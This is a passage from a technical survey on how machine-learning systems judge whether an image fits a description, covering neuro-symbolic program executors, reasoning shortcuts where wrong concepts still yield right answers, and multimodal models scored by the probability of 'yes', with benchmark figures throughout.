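Both rules give a yes here, but they can give different answers when the classifiers are unsure. If an object scores 0.6 for "red" and 0.6 for "cube", the first rule gives 0.6 and the second 0.36, so only the first result passes a 0.5 threshold. Multiplying is correct if the two judgements are independent, while taking the smaller value gives the highest probability that the two scores allow. Changing the description to "a red, red cube" lowers the product to 0.216 but leaves the smaller value at 0.6, and a person would not change their answer either. So even a fixed rule involves a choice that can't be inferred from the description.

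Either way, the executor handles binding. Without object 1, the picture still contains something red and something cubic, but they are different objects, so the score drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

### Adding "left of"

For a relation, the system needs a score for every pair of objects. Let R_ji be the learned probability that object i is to the left of object j. The Relate operation computes

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j \text{in}_j\,R_{ji}$$

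where the weights in_j add up to 1 and show which object the sentence is referring to. In "there is a red cube left of the sphere", they come from the scores for "sphere". The executor divides each probability p by 1 − p and rescales the results to sum to one. If the three objects score 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 for "sphere", the third gets a weight of about 0.99.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.8 to object 1 being left of object 3. Then object 1 scores about 0.8 for the relation and 0.9 for "red cube", and the sentence scores about 0.8. For "there is a sphere left of the red cube", the program picks out object 1 and looks for a sphere to its left. If the classifier gives 0.1 to object 3 being left of object 1, this sentence scores about 0.1. Changing the order of the words changes the program, and therefore the score.

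The formula assumes there is only one sphere. With two equally clear spheres, each gets a weight of one half, so a red cube that is left of one (0.9) and right of the other (0.1) scores 0.5. But a person would say that "a red cube left of a sphere" is plainly true. Mao and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and wrote separate operations for captions of the form "There is a box right of a cylinder". With these, the system was 97.0% accurate at judging whether a caption fitted a picture, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network. They had to retrain only the parser, since the visual concepts carried over unchanged.

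### Learning from a tenth of the pictures

The system learns from pictures, questions and answers, without labels for the objects' colours or shapes. Its operations work on probabilities, so training can slightly adjust the concept vectors after a wrong answer. The parser learns by trial and error. Mao and colleagues began with simple questions about scenes with few objects, and found that without this start the visual part never did better than guessing.

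The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner was tested on CLEVR, the computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes from the previous section. MAC and TbD are neural networks that also have to learn how to carry out each step, and TbD needed 700,000 example programs as well.

| System | Accuracy with all training pictures | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
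| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) gives the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner's lead with 10% of the data as 14%, but the original results show about 30 points. The model has this advantage because it does not have to learn how to carry out "how many" or "exists". Exact execution also helped Andreas and colleagues' regular expressions.

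The fixed operations also work on longer sentences. After training on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, the system scored 98.8% when scenes could have more objects and questions could be longer. TbD, the next best, scored 91.9%.

These figures are now dated, and CLEVR was always an easy dataset for learning words, with only three shapes and eight colours. On questions about photographs, the system did only about as well as the ordinary networks it was compared with.

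### Fixed structure, learned words

| Part of the description | What applies it | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| "red", "cube" | concept vectors and attribute networks | learned |
| "left of" | a classifier for pairs of objects | learned |
| "red" and "cube" hold of the same object | the smaller of the two scores | fixed |
| "there is" | the largest score | fixed |
| "how many" | the sum of the scores | fixed |
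| which words belong together | the parser | learned |

If the system were trained on answers in which "red" and "blue" were swapped throughout, it would learn just as well and run the same kinds of programs, but "red" would pick out blue things. The fixed rules guarantee only that the system applies its concepts of "red" and "cube" to the same object. The training answers tie those concepts to ours, though even correct answers may not be enough, as the next section explains.

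On CLEVR, the system classified colours, shapes, materials and sizes with about 99% accuracy. It did less well on spatial relations, which it could learn only indirectly because CLEVR contains no direct questions about whether one object is left of another.

The fixed rules also cover some of the descriptions that a bag of words can't handle. "Only red cubes" means the number of red cubes equals the number of objects, and the executor can compare two counts. The CLEVR operations don't include "not", but adding it would be easy, because the score for "no red cube" is 1 minus the score for "a red cube".

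But rules that are exact when the facts are certain can give inconsistent results when the facts are uncertain. If ten objects each have a 0.1 probability of being red, "exists" returns 0.1, while the count, which adds the scores, returns 1. The system would then give a low probability that the picture contains anything red, yet count one red object. Mao and colleagues note that one can round the scores to yes or no when answering questions, which removes the contradiction.

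### Finding the step that failed

An executor produces a result for every operation, so a wrong answer can be traced to the step that failed, whereas CLIP gives only a single score. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the question was "What is the color of the big box left of the blue metal cylinder?" and the program stopped at its first step because it found no blue metal cylinder. The parser and the rules had worked, and the system had the cylinder's colour and shape right, but the material classifier had wrongly labelled it as rubber.

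In another case, the question referred to "the big metal object" when the scene contained more than one, and the program reported that the reference was ambiguous. In a Minecraft scene, the detector missed a pig behind a tree, so no later step could have found it.

The record can also expose a right answer reached the wrong way. For one photograph, the system answered correctly even though it had located a dish instead of a cake. The record shows which step to check, but someone still has to look at the picture to notice that the object is a dish.

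### Words the system has no place for

Mao and colleagues used hand-written rules to pick out the concept words in each question from a predefined list. The 2022 system uses no such list. It turns each word into its own concept and learns from questions and answers how the word combines with its neighbours. "Shiny", for instance, becomes a filter that applies to the noun that follows it.

This opens the vocabulary to any word in the training questions, but assumes that each word has only one meaning. The researchers left out CLEVR sentences containing a word with more than one meaning. Synonyms are also separate concepts, so "shiny" and "metallic" will pick out the same objects only if training makes their vectors similar. Rewording a description could therefore change which objects it picks out, even though the rules for combining words are exact.

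Other words need a new operation rather than a new concept. Mao and colleagues had to add an operation for superlatives so that the system could handle "the closest creature" in questions about Minecraft scenes. More training on the existing operations would not have supplied it. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (2024) gives a harder case, "the longer row of meatballs". A detector can find the meatballs, but it is not obvious how a program should group them into rows.

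Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu accept the predefined operations and concepts as a drawback of the approach. They describe two ways to extend the vocabulary besides learning from grammar. A system can build new concepts from old ones, or a language model can translate a sentence into a program and introduce a new symbol for each concept it needs. The second method works for almost any word, but each new symbol has no meaning until the system learns one through training.

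### What translation can lose

On CLEVR, the parser's programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time when run on the true object labels. However, CLEVR's questions were generated from programs, so every question has a program for the parser to recover, which may not be true of descriptions that people write freely. "There are two red cubes" could mean exactly two or at least two, and a program has to encode one meaning. A parser without "slightly" in its vocabulary might turn "a slightly reddish cube" into a search for red cubes. The executor would run that search correctly, and no later step could detect that the word was lost.

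When the parser is learned from answers, a wrong program can also get the same reward as the right one, because "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" can refer to the same object in a particular picture. To limit this, Mao and colleagues give less weight during training to programs that the parser scores as improbable.

For an executor, we therefore need to measure agreement twice. A person can label pictures once using the original English and once using the program written out in words. If the two sets of labels differ, the parser has changed the meaning. If they match but the system's labels differ, the error is in perception or the rules.

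### Learning a word from one picture

When a description contains an unknown word, the system can try to learn it on the spot. *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) does this from a picture and a sentence such as "the object left of the yellow cube is red". The executor already knows "left", "yellow" and "cube", so it can find the object that "red" describes.

"Red" could still refer to the object's colour, shape or material, so a second sentence, "red is a kind of color", specifies that it is a colour. FALCON represents each concept as a box in a high-dimensional space and each object as a tiny box, and an object fits a concept to the extent that it lies inside the concept's box. A network uses the example and the new word's relation to known concepts to propose several boxes for the word, and FALCON keeps the one that best fits the example.

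| Accuracy on questions about new concepts | Example only | Example and extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR shapes | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| Birds | 76.4% | 81.3% |

The gain on CLEVR is large because the ambiguity there is nearly complete. Even when every example of the new concept also had another unfamiliar property, FALCON reached 88.3% with the sentences. On more varied photographs it scored only 56.0%, one point above MAC.

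FALCON also shows how an executor can stop being a text bottleneck. The example picture changes the box, which changes the labels, but the description still contains only the word "red". A reader would have to inspect the box to see what the system has learned.

### Finding a program that fits the examples

A few-shot classifier can also produce a program as its description. *Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) converts each picture into a list of objects with their positions and attributes, then searches for a program, such as "all objects are spheres", that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. The classifier labels new pictures by running that program, which serves as the text bottleneck.

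Pix2Code scored 90.1% on relations among flat coloured shapes, compared with 59.7% for a neural network. It scored 71.5% against the network's 66.7% on CURI, a harder set of three-dimensional scenes. But it scored lower than the network on unfamiliar concepts that involved counting, 55.5% against 62.2%. These figures count a task as a 50% guess if the search found no program in time. Accuracy was still only 65.7% on the counting tasks where it did find one, so some programs probably fitted the examples without capturing the concept.

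A person can edit Pix2Code's programs or remove a misleading building block from its library, but its vocabulary is limited to the attributes that its object extractor recognises. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, replace that extractor with a general vision-language model. The model looks at the examples and proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, such as "birthday cake", "colorful" and "blow". It then identifies which appear in each picture, and a search combines them into programs with "and", "or", "not" and counting. If several programs fit equally well, the search gives priority to words that are common in the positive examples and rare in the negative ones.

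In one task, the model alone proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", which also fit a picture that the rule should have excluded. The search can require candles and a birthday cake together, and it rejects rules that fail on the examples. Across five datasets, the search raised the average accuracy of one small model, InternVL3-8B, from 57.4% to 70.9%. The structure of the rules is again exact, but "colorful" now means whatever the vision-language model classifies as colorful.

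### Language models that write the program

A language model can also do the parser's job by writing a program that calls pretrained vision models, as in *VisProg*, the system from *Visual Programming* (2022). In a manual check of about 100 examples per task, wrong programs were the main source of error on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and affected 16% of the examples. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) repeated the check and found very few wrong programs. Most errors came from the vision models. The two checks may have used different samples and language models, but the comparison suggests that translating questions into programs has become much more reliable than perception.

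A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) cut the share of programs that crashed from 12.8% to 4.8% with one set of operations, partly by adding examples, but some of the programs that ran still failed to find the right object. The 2024 self-training paper describes a program that searched for a squirrel in a picture of a dog. The code was correct, but the detector labeled the dog as a squirrel.

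Models that write unrestricted code can also redefine a word without anyone noticing. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) describes models that ignored a ready-made perception function and wrote their own colour tests. One set the lower limit for "yellow" at hue 20, saturation 100 and brightness 100, without checking it against the pictures. Such limits sometimes detected nothing, even in games with strongly contrasting colours. The variable was still called "yellow", which would have misled a reader who trusted the name.

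*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) adds a check against examples. A vision-language model writes Python programs to tell two groups of pictures apart and must repair any program that still gets a training picture wrong after optimisation. This would catch a "yellow" that detects nothing, but it might miss one that also covers orange if none of the training pictures is orange.

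Operations can have misleading names too. Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, asked language models to follow drawing instructions on a board of hexagonal tiles. An instruction such as "a blue flower" stands for seven tiles in a particular arrangement. The models either listed the tiles, wrote ordinary Python, or wrote Python with a library of 41 operations that people designed for the board. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of painted tiles that were correct with the share of required tiles that were painted.

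| Model | Listing tiles | Ordinary Python | Python with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.556 | 0.587 | 0.663 |

People scored 0.821. The library made no difference for the most literal instructions and helped most with abstract ones, by up to 0.21. The task is drawing pictures, not classifying them, but it isolates the effect of already having an operation for what a phrase means.

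Lisha and Tsarfaty then had the models write the library themselves from example instructions and finished boards. The results varied widely from run to run. One library by GPT-5.1 scored 0.816, but another made with the same method scored 0.700, worse than using no library. The lower-scoring library treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten operations depended on that mistake, and all seven painted the wrong tiles without raising an error.

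## Correct rules over wrongly learned concepts: reasoning shortcuts

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner combines words by exact rules, but it learned the meanings of "red" and "cube" only from the answers to questions. Under some rules, wrong concepts give the right answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls such a set of concepts a reasoning shortcut and illustrates it with a self-driving car.

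### The car that swaps pedestrians and red lights

The car has a camera and one rule, which is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network judges whether each frame contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and the rule turns these two judgements into an action. The training data consist of frames and correct actions, without labels for pedestrians or red lights.

Suppose the network learns a "pedestrian" output that responds to red lights and a "red light" output that responds to pedestrians. The third and fourth columns below show that the car still acts correctly in every case.

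| In the frame | Swapped network's concepts | Correct action | Swapped car's action | Correct action in an emergency | Swapped ambulance's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | stop | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The four rows cover every possibility, so more footage with the same kind of labels would never expose the swap. In the last two columns, an ambulance reuses the network with an added rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. It waits at a red light on an empty road and drives on when someone is crossing.

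The formal definition has two conditions. Let 𝓛 be the average log-probability that the system assigns to the correct training labels, C the concepts it predicts and G the true ones. A reasoning shortcut satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^{*}(G\mid X)$$

The first condition is that no other setting of the network's weights would fit the training labels better. The second is that the concepts are wrong. An ordinary mistake about pedestrians lowers 𝓛, so further training tends to correct it, but the swap does not lower 𝓛.

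### Counting the ways to be wrong

Shortcuts exist because the rule discards information. "Stop" follows from three of the four combinations of concepts, so the label doesn't show which one was present. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, compares an "or" rule like this one with a rule that gives each of the four combinations its own label. With the second rule, a network that gets every label right must also have the concepts right.

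To count the shortcuts, let β be the rule, which maps combinations of concepts to labels, and let α be a function that replaces each true combination g with the combination the network outputs. A replacement is harmless to accuracy if the label stays the same for every combination in the training data:

$$\text{number of shortcuts}=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}\big]-1$$

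The final 1 excludes the correct concepts from the count. For the car, each of the three "stop" combinations can turn into any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, while the single "go" combination has to stay as it is. Subtracting 1 leaves 26 shortcuts. The swap is one of them, and another outputs "red light" for everything that calls for stopping. If the car also had to stop for stop signs, seven combinations would share a label, and there would be 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542, shortcuts.

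The formula assumes that each picture determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any replacement. It counts only the shortcuts that training could produce, so experiments are needed to find out how often training does produce one.

### Symmetries, and why checking for them is hard

The swap works because "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. In one example, a system must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four outputs, using each digit once. The only other constraints are that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, but only one is intended, so the other seven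 are shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues show that testing whether each pair of words can trade places doesn't find every shortcut. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting 0 as one more than 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but adding one to every digit in the same way gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies both constraints.

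They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment is enough to show that a shortcut exists, and checking it is quick. Showing that there are none may require ruling out every alternative, which in the worst case is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. No known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof assumes that the intended assignment is given in advance and covers only one-to-one assignments, so it leaves out shortcuts that merge two concepts, like the car that reports a red light whenever it should stop.

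A worst-case result is a poor guide to any particular task, and a standard solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, the largest of which had 21 concepts. It found no one-to-one shortcuts in two of the four digit tasks, but reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in both driving tasks. Takemura and colleagues gave it only a few made-up examples for each driving task, so full training data might exclude many of these alternatives. Still, they had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts to remove every shortcut from one driving task, and their method failed on the other.

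### Right sums from wrong digits

To test whether networks learn these shortcuts in practice, Marconato and colleagues tried three systems on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. DeepProbLog runs the addition rule on the network's digit probabilities, much as Mao and colleagues' executor runs its programs. Logic Tensor Networks also apply the rule when predicting, but with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Semantic Loss penalises digits that contradict the sum during training, while a separate layer of the network predicts the sum.

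In the first experiment, the training set included every combination of digits. Of 30 models of each kind, all selected for fitting the sums almost perfectly, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. These networks processed both digits together, so they could read a 1 and a 7 as two 4s and still get the sum right. When the same network had to read each digit separately, the share fell to zero for all three. The network then had to give two identical digits the same value, and only 4 added to itself makes 8.

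Reading the digits separately stopped working when the training set had gaps. In the second experiment, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight made of even digits and eight of odd ones. A network can mistake even digits for odd ones and odd for even and still get these sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7, for instance, both make 12. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the sums and the digits, and shows the effect of several remedies.

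| Training | DeepProbLog: sums | Digits | Semantic Loss: sums | Digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| With an entropy term | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| With concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| With concept labels and reconstruction | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
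| With concept labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| With all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Logic Tensor Networks give the most informative result in the first row because they use the rule in every prediction. They scored 98.1 on sums and 0.3 on digits. Guessing digits at random would score about 10, so a score near zero means the network had learned a consistent system of wrong digits.

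### What the remedies achieve, and what they cost

Suppose the training data contain just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first new sum fixes the value of 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2. Where well-chosen data work, they are the remedy that takes the least effort, but they can't help in the car example, where the data already cover every case.

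One can also train the same concepts on several tasks. If the network must say whether the first digit is larger as well as give the sum, the reading above fails, because it turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4. But a network could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The 2026 survey recommends products instead of comparisons, and Marconato and colleagues state there that sums and products together leave only the intended reading. This is a mistake, because neither changes when two digits trade places. A network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3. All three tasks are needed to settle these four digits.

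In the 2023 experiments, though, training on products as well as sums worked very well. On three particular pairs of digits, Semantic Loss scored 99.5 on sums and 0.0 on digits when it trained on sums alone. When it trained on products alone, it scored 100 on products and 76.1 on digits. With both tasks, it scored 100 on the tasks and 99.8 on digits, and the other two systems also scored above 98 on digits. This approach requires a second set of labels and a second task that breaks the right symmetries. Training on multiple tasks may also explain why the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner identified attributes so well without attribute labels. Its training questions used the same words in many combinations, and each kind of question worked like another task.

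Editing the rules has a similar effect. The survey suggests adding to the car's rules that red and green lights never appear together. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then contradict the rules whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This requires an expert who knows which rule to add, and some rules, such as those of arithmetic, can't be changed to help a network tell 4 from 5.

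Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as "4", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit, so merging concepts increases the reconstruction error. Swapping concepts doesn't increase it, because a network that consistently labels every 2 as "3" and every 3 as "2" preserves the information needed to redraw them. In the table, reconstruction alone left the digit scores at zero and lowered two of the three scores for sums. It is also hard to apply outside simple images, since redrawing a street from a list of concepts is a much harder problem than deciding whether to stop.

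The entropy term rewards a network for using all concepts about equally often. It is easy to apply, but it doesn't favour the right concepts over wrong ones that are equally varied, and it works against the right concepts if some of them really are rare. By itself, it raised the digit score only for Logic Tensor Networks, whose score on sums got worse. DeepProbLog's score on sums rose from 85.1 to 98.1, but its digit score stayed at 0.1.

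The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the four-output example, two labels are enough. Learning that the first output is 0 eliminates six of the eight assignments, and learning the second leaves only one. But in the table, concept labels helped surprisingly little until the researchers combined them with the entropy term, which brought two systems to 88.0 and 98.6. Semantic Loss did best with concept labels and reconstruction but reached only 61.5, probably because its separate layer can predict sums without predicting the digits well.

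If a shortcut remains, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts the shortcut affects. A method called BEARS trains five to ten networks and rewards them for solving the task with different concepts. One network may swap pedestrians and red lights while another identifies both correctly, but all of them recognise green lights because the rules allow no alternative. Averaging their outputs therefore gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for pedestrians and red lights.

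A single network that judges each concept independently can't do this properly. On a frame with one pedestrian, it would have to give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. The rule would then give "go" a probability of 25%, the product of the probabilities that each is absent. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this problem by using one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. Neither method corrects any concept. According to Marconato and colleagues in the survey, their practical use is to show which concepts people should label first, which reduces the number of labels needed.

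### What a reader can tell from the program

Someone inspecting the swapped car would find a short, sensible rule that the executor carries out exactly. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the recorded reason will be "red light". Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is on does not show that it stops for people in the road if that output responds to traffic lights.

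Measuring agreement on the car's own rule wouldn't reveal the swap either. A person who applies "there is a pedestrian or a red light" to the frames will always give the same answer as the swapped network. They disagree only on a different description, such as "there is a pedestrian". An unusual picture can reveal that an interpreter takes "striped" to mean "outdoors", but no picture can reveal the swap while the description stays the same. So a test of shared meaning has to reuse the words in new sentences, ideally one word at a time.

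The swap could be even harder to notice in a few-shot classifier that searches for a program to fit its examples, as Pix2Code does. Given some frames with pedestrians and some without, it would find that "there is a red light" fits them perfectly and print that as its description. It would then label new frames with perfect accuracy, but a person who relied on the description would look for traffic lights instead of pedestrians.

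If the network has only swapped the two concepts, anyone can fix it by comparing its outputs with a few labelled frames and swapping the names. If it has merged them, renaming doesn't help, because the network doesn't distinguish between them. Another check, which needs no labels, is to train several networks and compare their concepts. Disagreement suggests a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

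### Training the words separately

A model does not have to learn "pedestrian" from driving decisions. One can train a pedestrian detector on images in which people have labeled the pedestrians, freeze it, and let the executor call it. Many systems in which a language model writes the program already use pretrained detectors this way.

This removes the reason for the swap. A detector that wrongly responds to red lights will not match its own training labels, however well the car drives. Freezing the detector then prevents training on the later task from changing what its output means. Marconato and colleagues tested this on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 concepts, using DeepProbLog to apply the rules.

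| How the system learned its concepts | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| From actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| From actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| From actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| From concept labels only, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Separate training raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by nearly 7. A developer who looked only at action scores would choose one of the first two systems, which have the worst concepts. Training on actions and concept labels together produced equally good concepts and lowered the action score by only half as much, so freezing brought no measurable benefit here.

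A score of 60.3 is still far from reliable, even though the network was trained only on human labels. This is partly because annotators marked the concepts that justify a left turn as absent in many frames where turning left was the correct action. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to mark them as absent too, so the executor can apply its rule for left turns perfectly even though the rule's conditions are almost never met.

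The 2026 survey also points out that a flexible network may fit the labels for familiar combinations of concepts and go wrong on others. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 21 yes/no concepts have about two million. A detector trained on pictures that show pedestrians only at zebra crossings may have learned to detect zebra crossings, an ordinary shortcut unrelated to the rules. Using a large pretrained model to produce the labels saves money, but such models can get even basic concepts wrong, and the detector will learn their errors.

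The reply therefore holds for words that people have labelled carefully and in varied pictures, as long as the detectors stay frozen. When a word has no labels, the system has to learn it from the answers that the word helps to produce, and the same symmetries can again lead it to learn the wrong concept.

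## Generative multimodal models asked whether an image fits a description

Anyone can use a generative multimodal model as an interpreter by putting the description into a question about the image and checking whether the answer is yes. This method doesn't need a separate classifier for each word.

### The probability of "yes"

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turned such answers into a score. They wanted to measure how well generated pictures match the text they are supposed to show. Their method, VQAScore, inserts the text into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A language model processes these together with the question and gives every possible next word a probability. The score is the probability of "Yes":

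$$f(x,w)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid x,\,q(w))$$

where q(w) is the question that contains the description w. Unlike CLIP's score, this one doesn't need a rival description for comparison.

Reading a yes or no from a model's probabilities requires deciding what counts as "Yes", because language models treat "Yes" and "yes" as different words. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.45. The answer is no if only the capitalised form counts, but yes if both forms do. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) separates four ways of reading off a yes or no, and argues that the choice can distort the results of a well-known benchmark.

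Lin and colleagues tested their score on Winoground and on EqBen, which also pairs two images with two captions. The table gives group scores.

| Interpreter | Winoground | EqBen |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| Probability of "Yes", LLaVA-1.5 | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Probability of "Yes", CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0% | 47.9% |
| People | 85.5% | n/a |

Both LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5, the model Lin and colleagues trained, take their picture vectors from a CLIP image encoder, so much of the improvement must come from what happens after the encoder. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's image encoder records which colour belongs to which shape, although these models also receive many vectors per picture instead of one.

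The gains covered most kinds of description. CLIP-FlanT5 scored 57.3% on spatial relations and 54.9% on counting, while CLIP scored 8.5% and 7.8%. On negation, CLIP-FlanT5 scored 60% and CLIP 0%, but every model's negation score is a multiple of 20, so that category may contain only a few cases.

Breaking the description into parts helps CLIP but lowered scores for these models. One method uses ChatGPT to turn the text into several simple questions, and it scored 9.8% on Winoground when CLIP-FlanT5 answered them. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one question was "is the someone talking angrily?", which leaves unclear which person is meant.

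These scores depend only on how the probabilities are ranked. A model that gives the right picture 0.95 and the wrong one 0.80 ranks them correctly, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both. In practice, when Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the simple questions from the method above, it answered yes to 80% of those whose correct answer was no.

### When the text decides the answer

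A multimodal model hallucinates when its output has no support in the picture. In description-driven hallucination, the text makes an answer likely before the picture counts for anything. Log-odds make this easy to see. They are the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), so 0 means an even chance. In a simple model, the text and the picture each contribute a term:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=t(w)+v(x,w)$$

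Suppose the description is "a kitchen with a refrigerator" and the picture shows a kitchen without one. Most kitchens have refrigerators, so the text alone contributes +2 to the log-odds of "yes". The picture contributes −1, so the total is +1, a probability of 0.73, and the model outputs "yes". Without the text's contribution, the total would be −1, a probability of 0.27, and the model would output "no". The picture lowered the probability, but not enough to change the answer. If the picture had contributed −4, the probability would have been 0.12.

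In this simple model, the text adds the same amount to every picture's score, so it doesn't change how the pictures rank. Removing that amount is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.88, the probability that corresponds to +2. Anyone with a few labelled counterexamples can notice that those scores are too high and raise the threshold. In a task where all the examples are positive, such as Andreas and colleagues' shapes task, there would be no counterexamples to reveal the problem.

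### Separating the text from the picture

Four controls help to show where an answer comes from.

| Control | Example | Correct answer | Another possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | "Is there a refrigerator?" about a grey square | no | the model has rarely seen blank images |
| False description | the same question about a kitchen without one | no | the model mistakes a cupboard for a refrigerator |
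| Reversed question | "Is this a kitchen without a refrigerator?" | yes | the model mishandles "without" |
| Altered object | "Does this bird have two legs?" about a picture with three | no | the model can't see the third leg |

Reversing the question removes only part of the text's influence. Divide the text's share into a general tendency to answer yes, a, and an expectation about the content, e. The two versions of the question then have these log-odds:

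$$\text{original}=a+e+v,\qquad \text{reversed}=a-e-v$$

Half their sum is a, and half their difference is e + v. In the kitchen example, if a is 0.5 and e is 1.5, the two questions give 1 and 0. Half the difference is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, so the corrected answer is still yes. Reversing the question can't remove the expectation that kitchens have refrigerators, because that expectation changes sign along with the question.

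One can measure that expectation by asking the question without the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) does something similar by having a model fill in the missing word in each sentence, once from the text alone and once with the image.

But no substitute for a picture is perfectly neutral. A grey square contains no refrigerator, so "no" is the correct answer and doesn't show what the text suggests. An unrelated photograph has the same drawback and adds distractions. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared such substitutes across 13 models. Accuracy was a median of 5.0 points lower with an unrelated image than with no image, while the median difference between noise and no image was 2.1 points. An estimate of the text's share therefore depends on the substitute, so it is safer to report results for more than one.

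### False counts and extra legs

The best-known test with false descriptions is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is no for half of them, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Some of the absent objects are chosen at random, some are common in the whole collection of photographs, and some often appear alongside what the picture shows, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. The common objects test whether the word alone biases a model toward yes. Objects like the skis also test whether the rest of the picture does, which a text-only control would miss.

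A model that does well on POPE may still accept a false description in another form. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models first counted the objects in pictures. For the pictures it had counted correctly, each model then received an instruction that overstated the number by one to five, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

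| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on POPE | 89.3% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Reply repeats the false number | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
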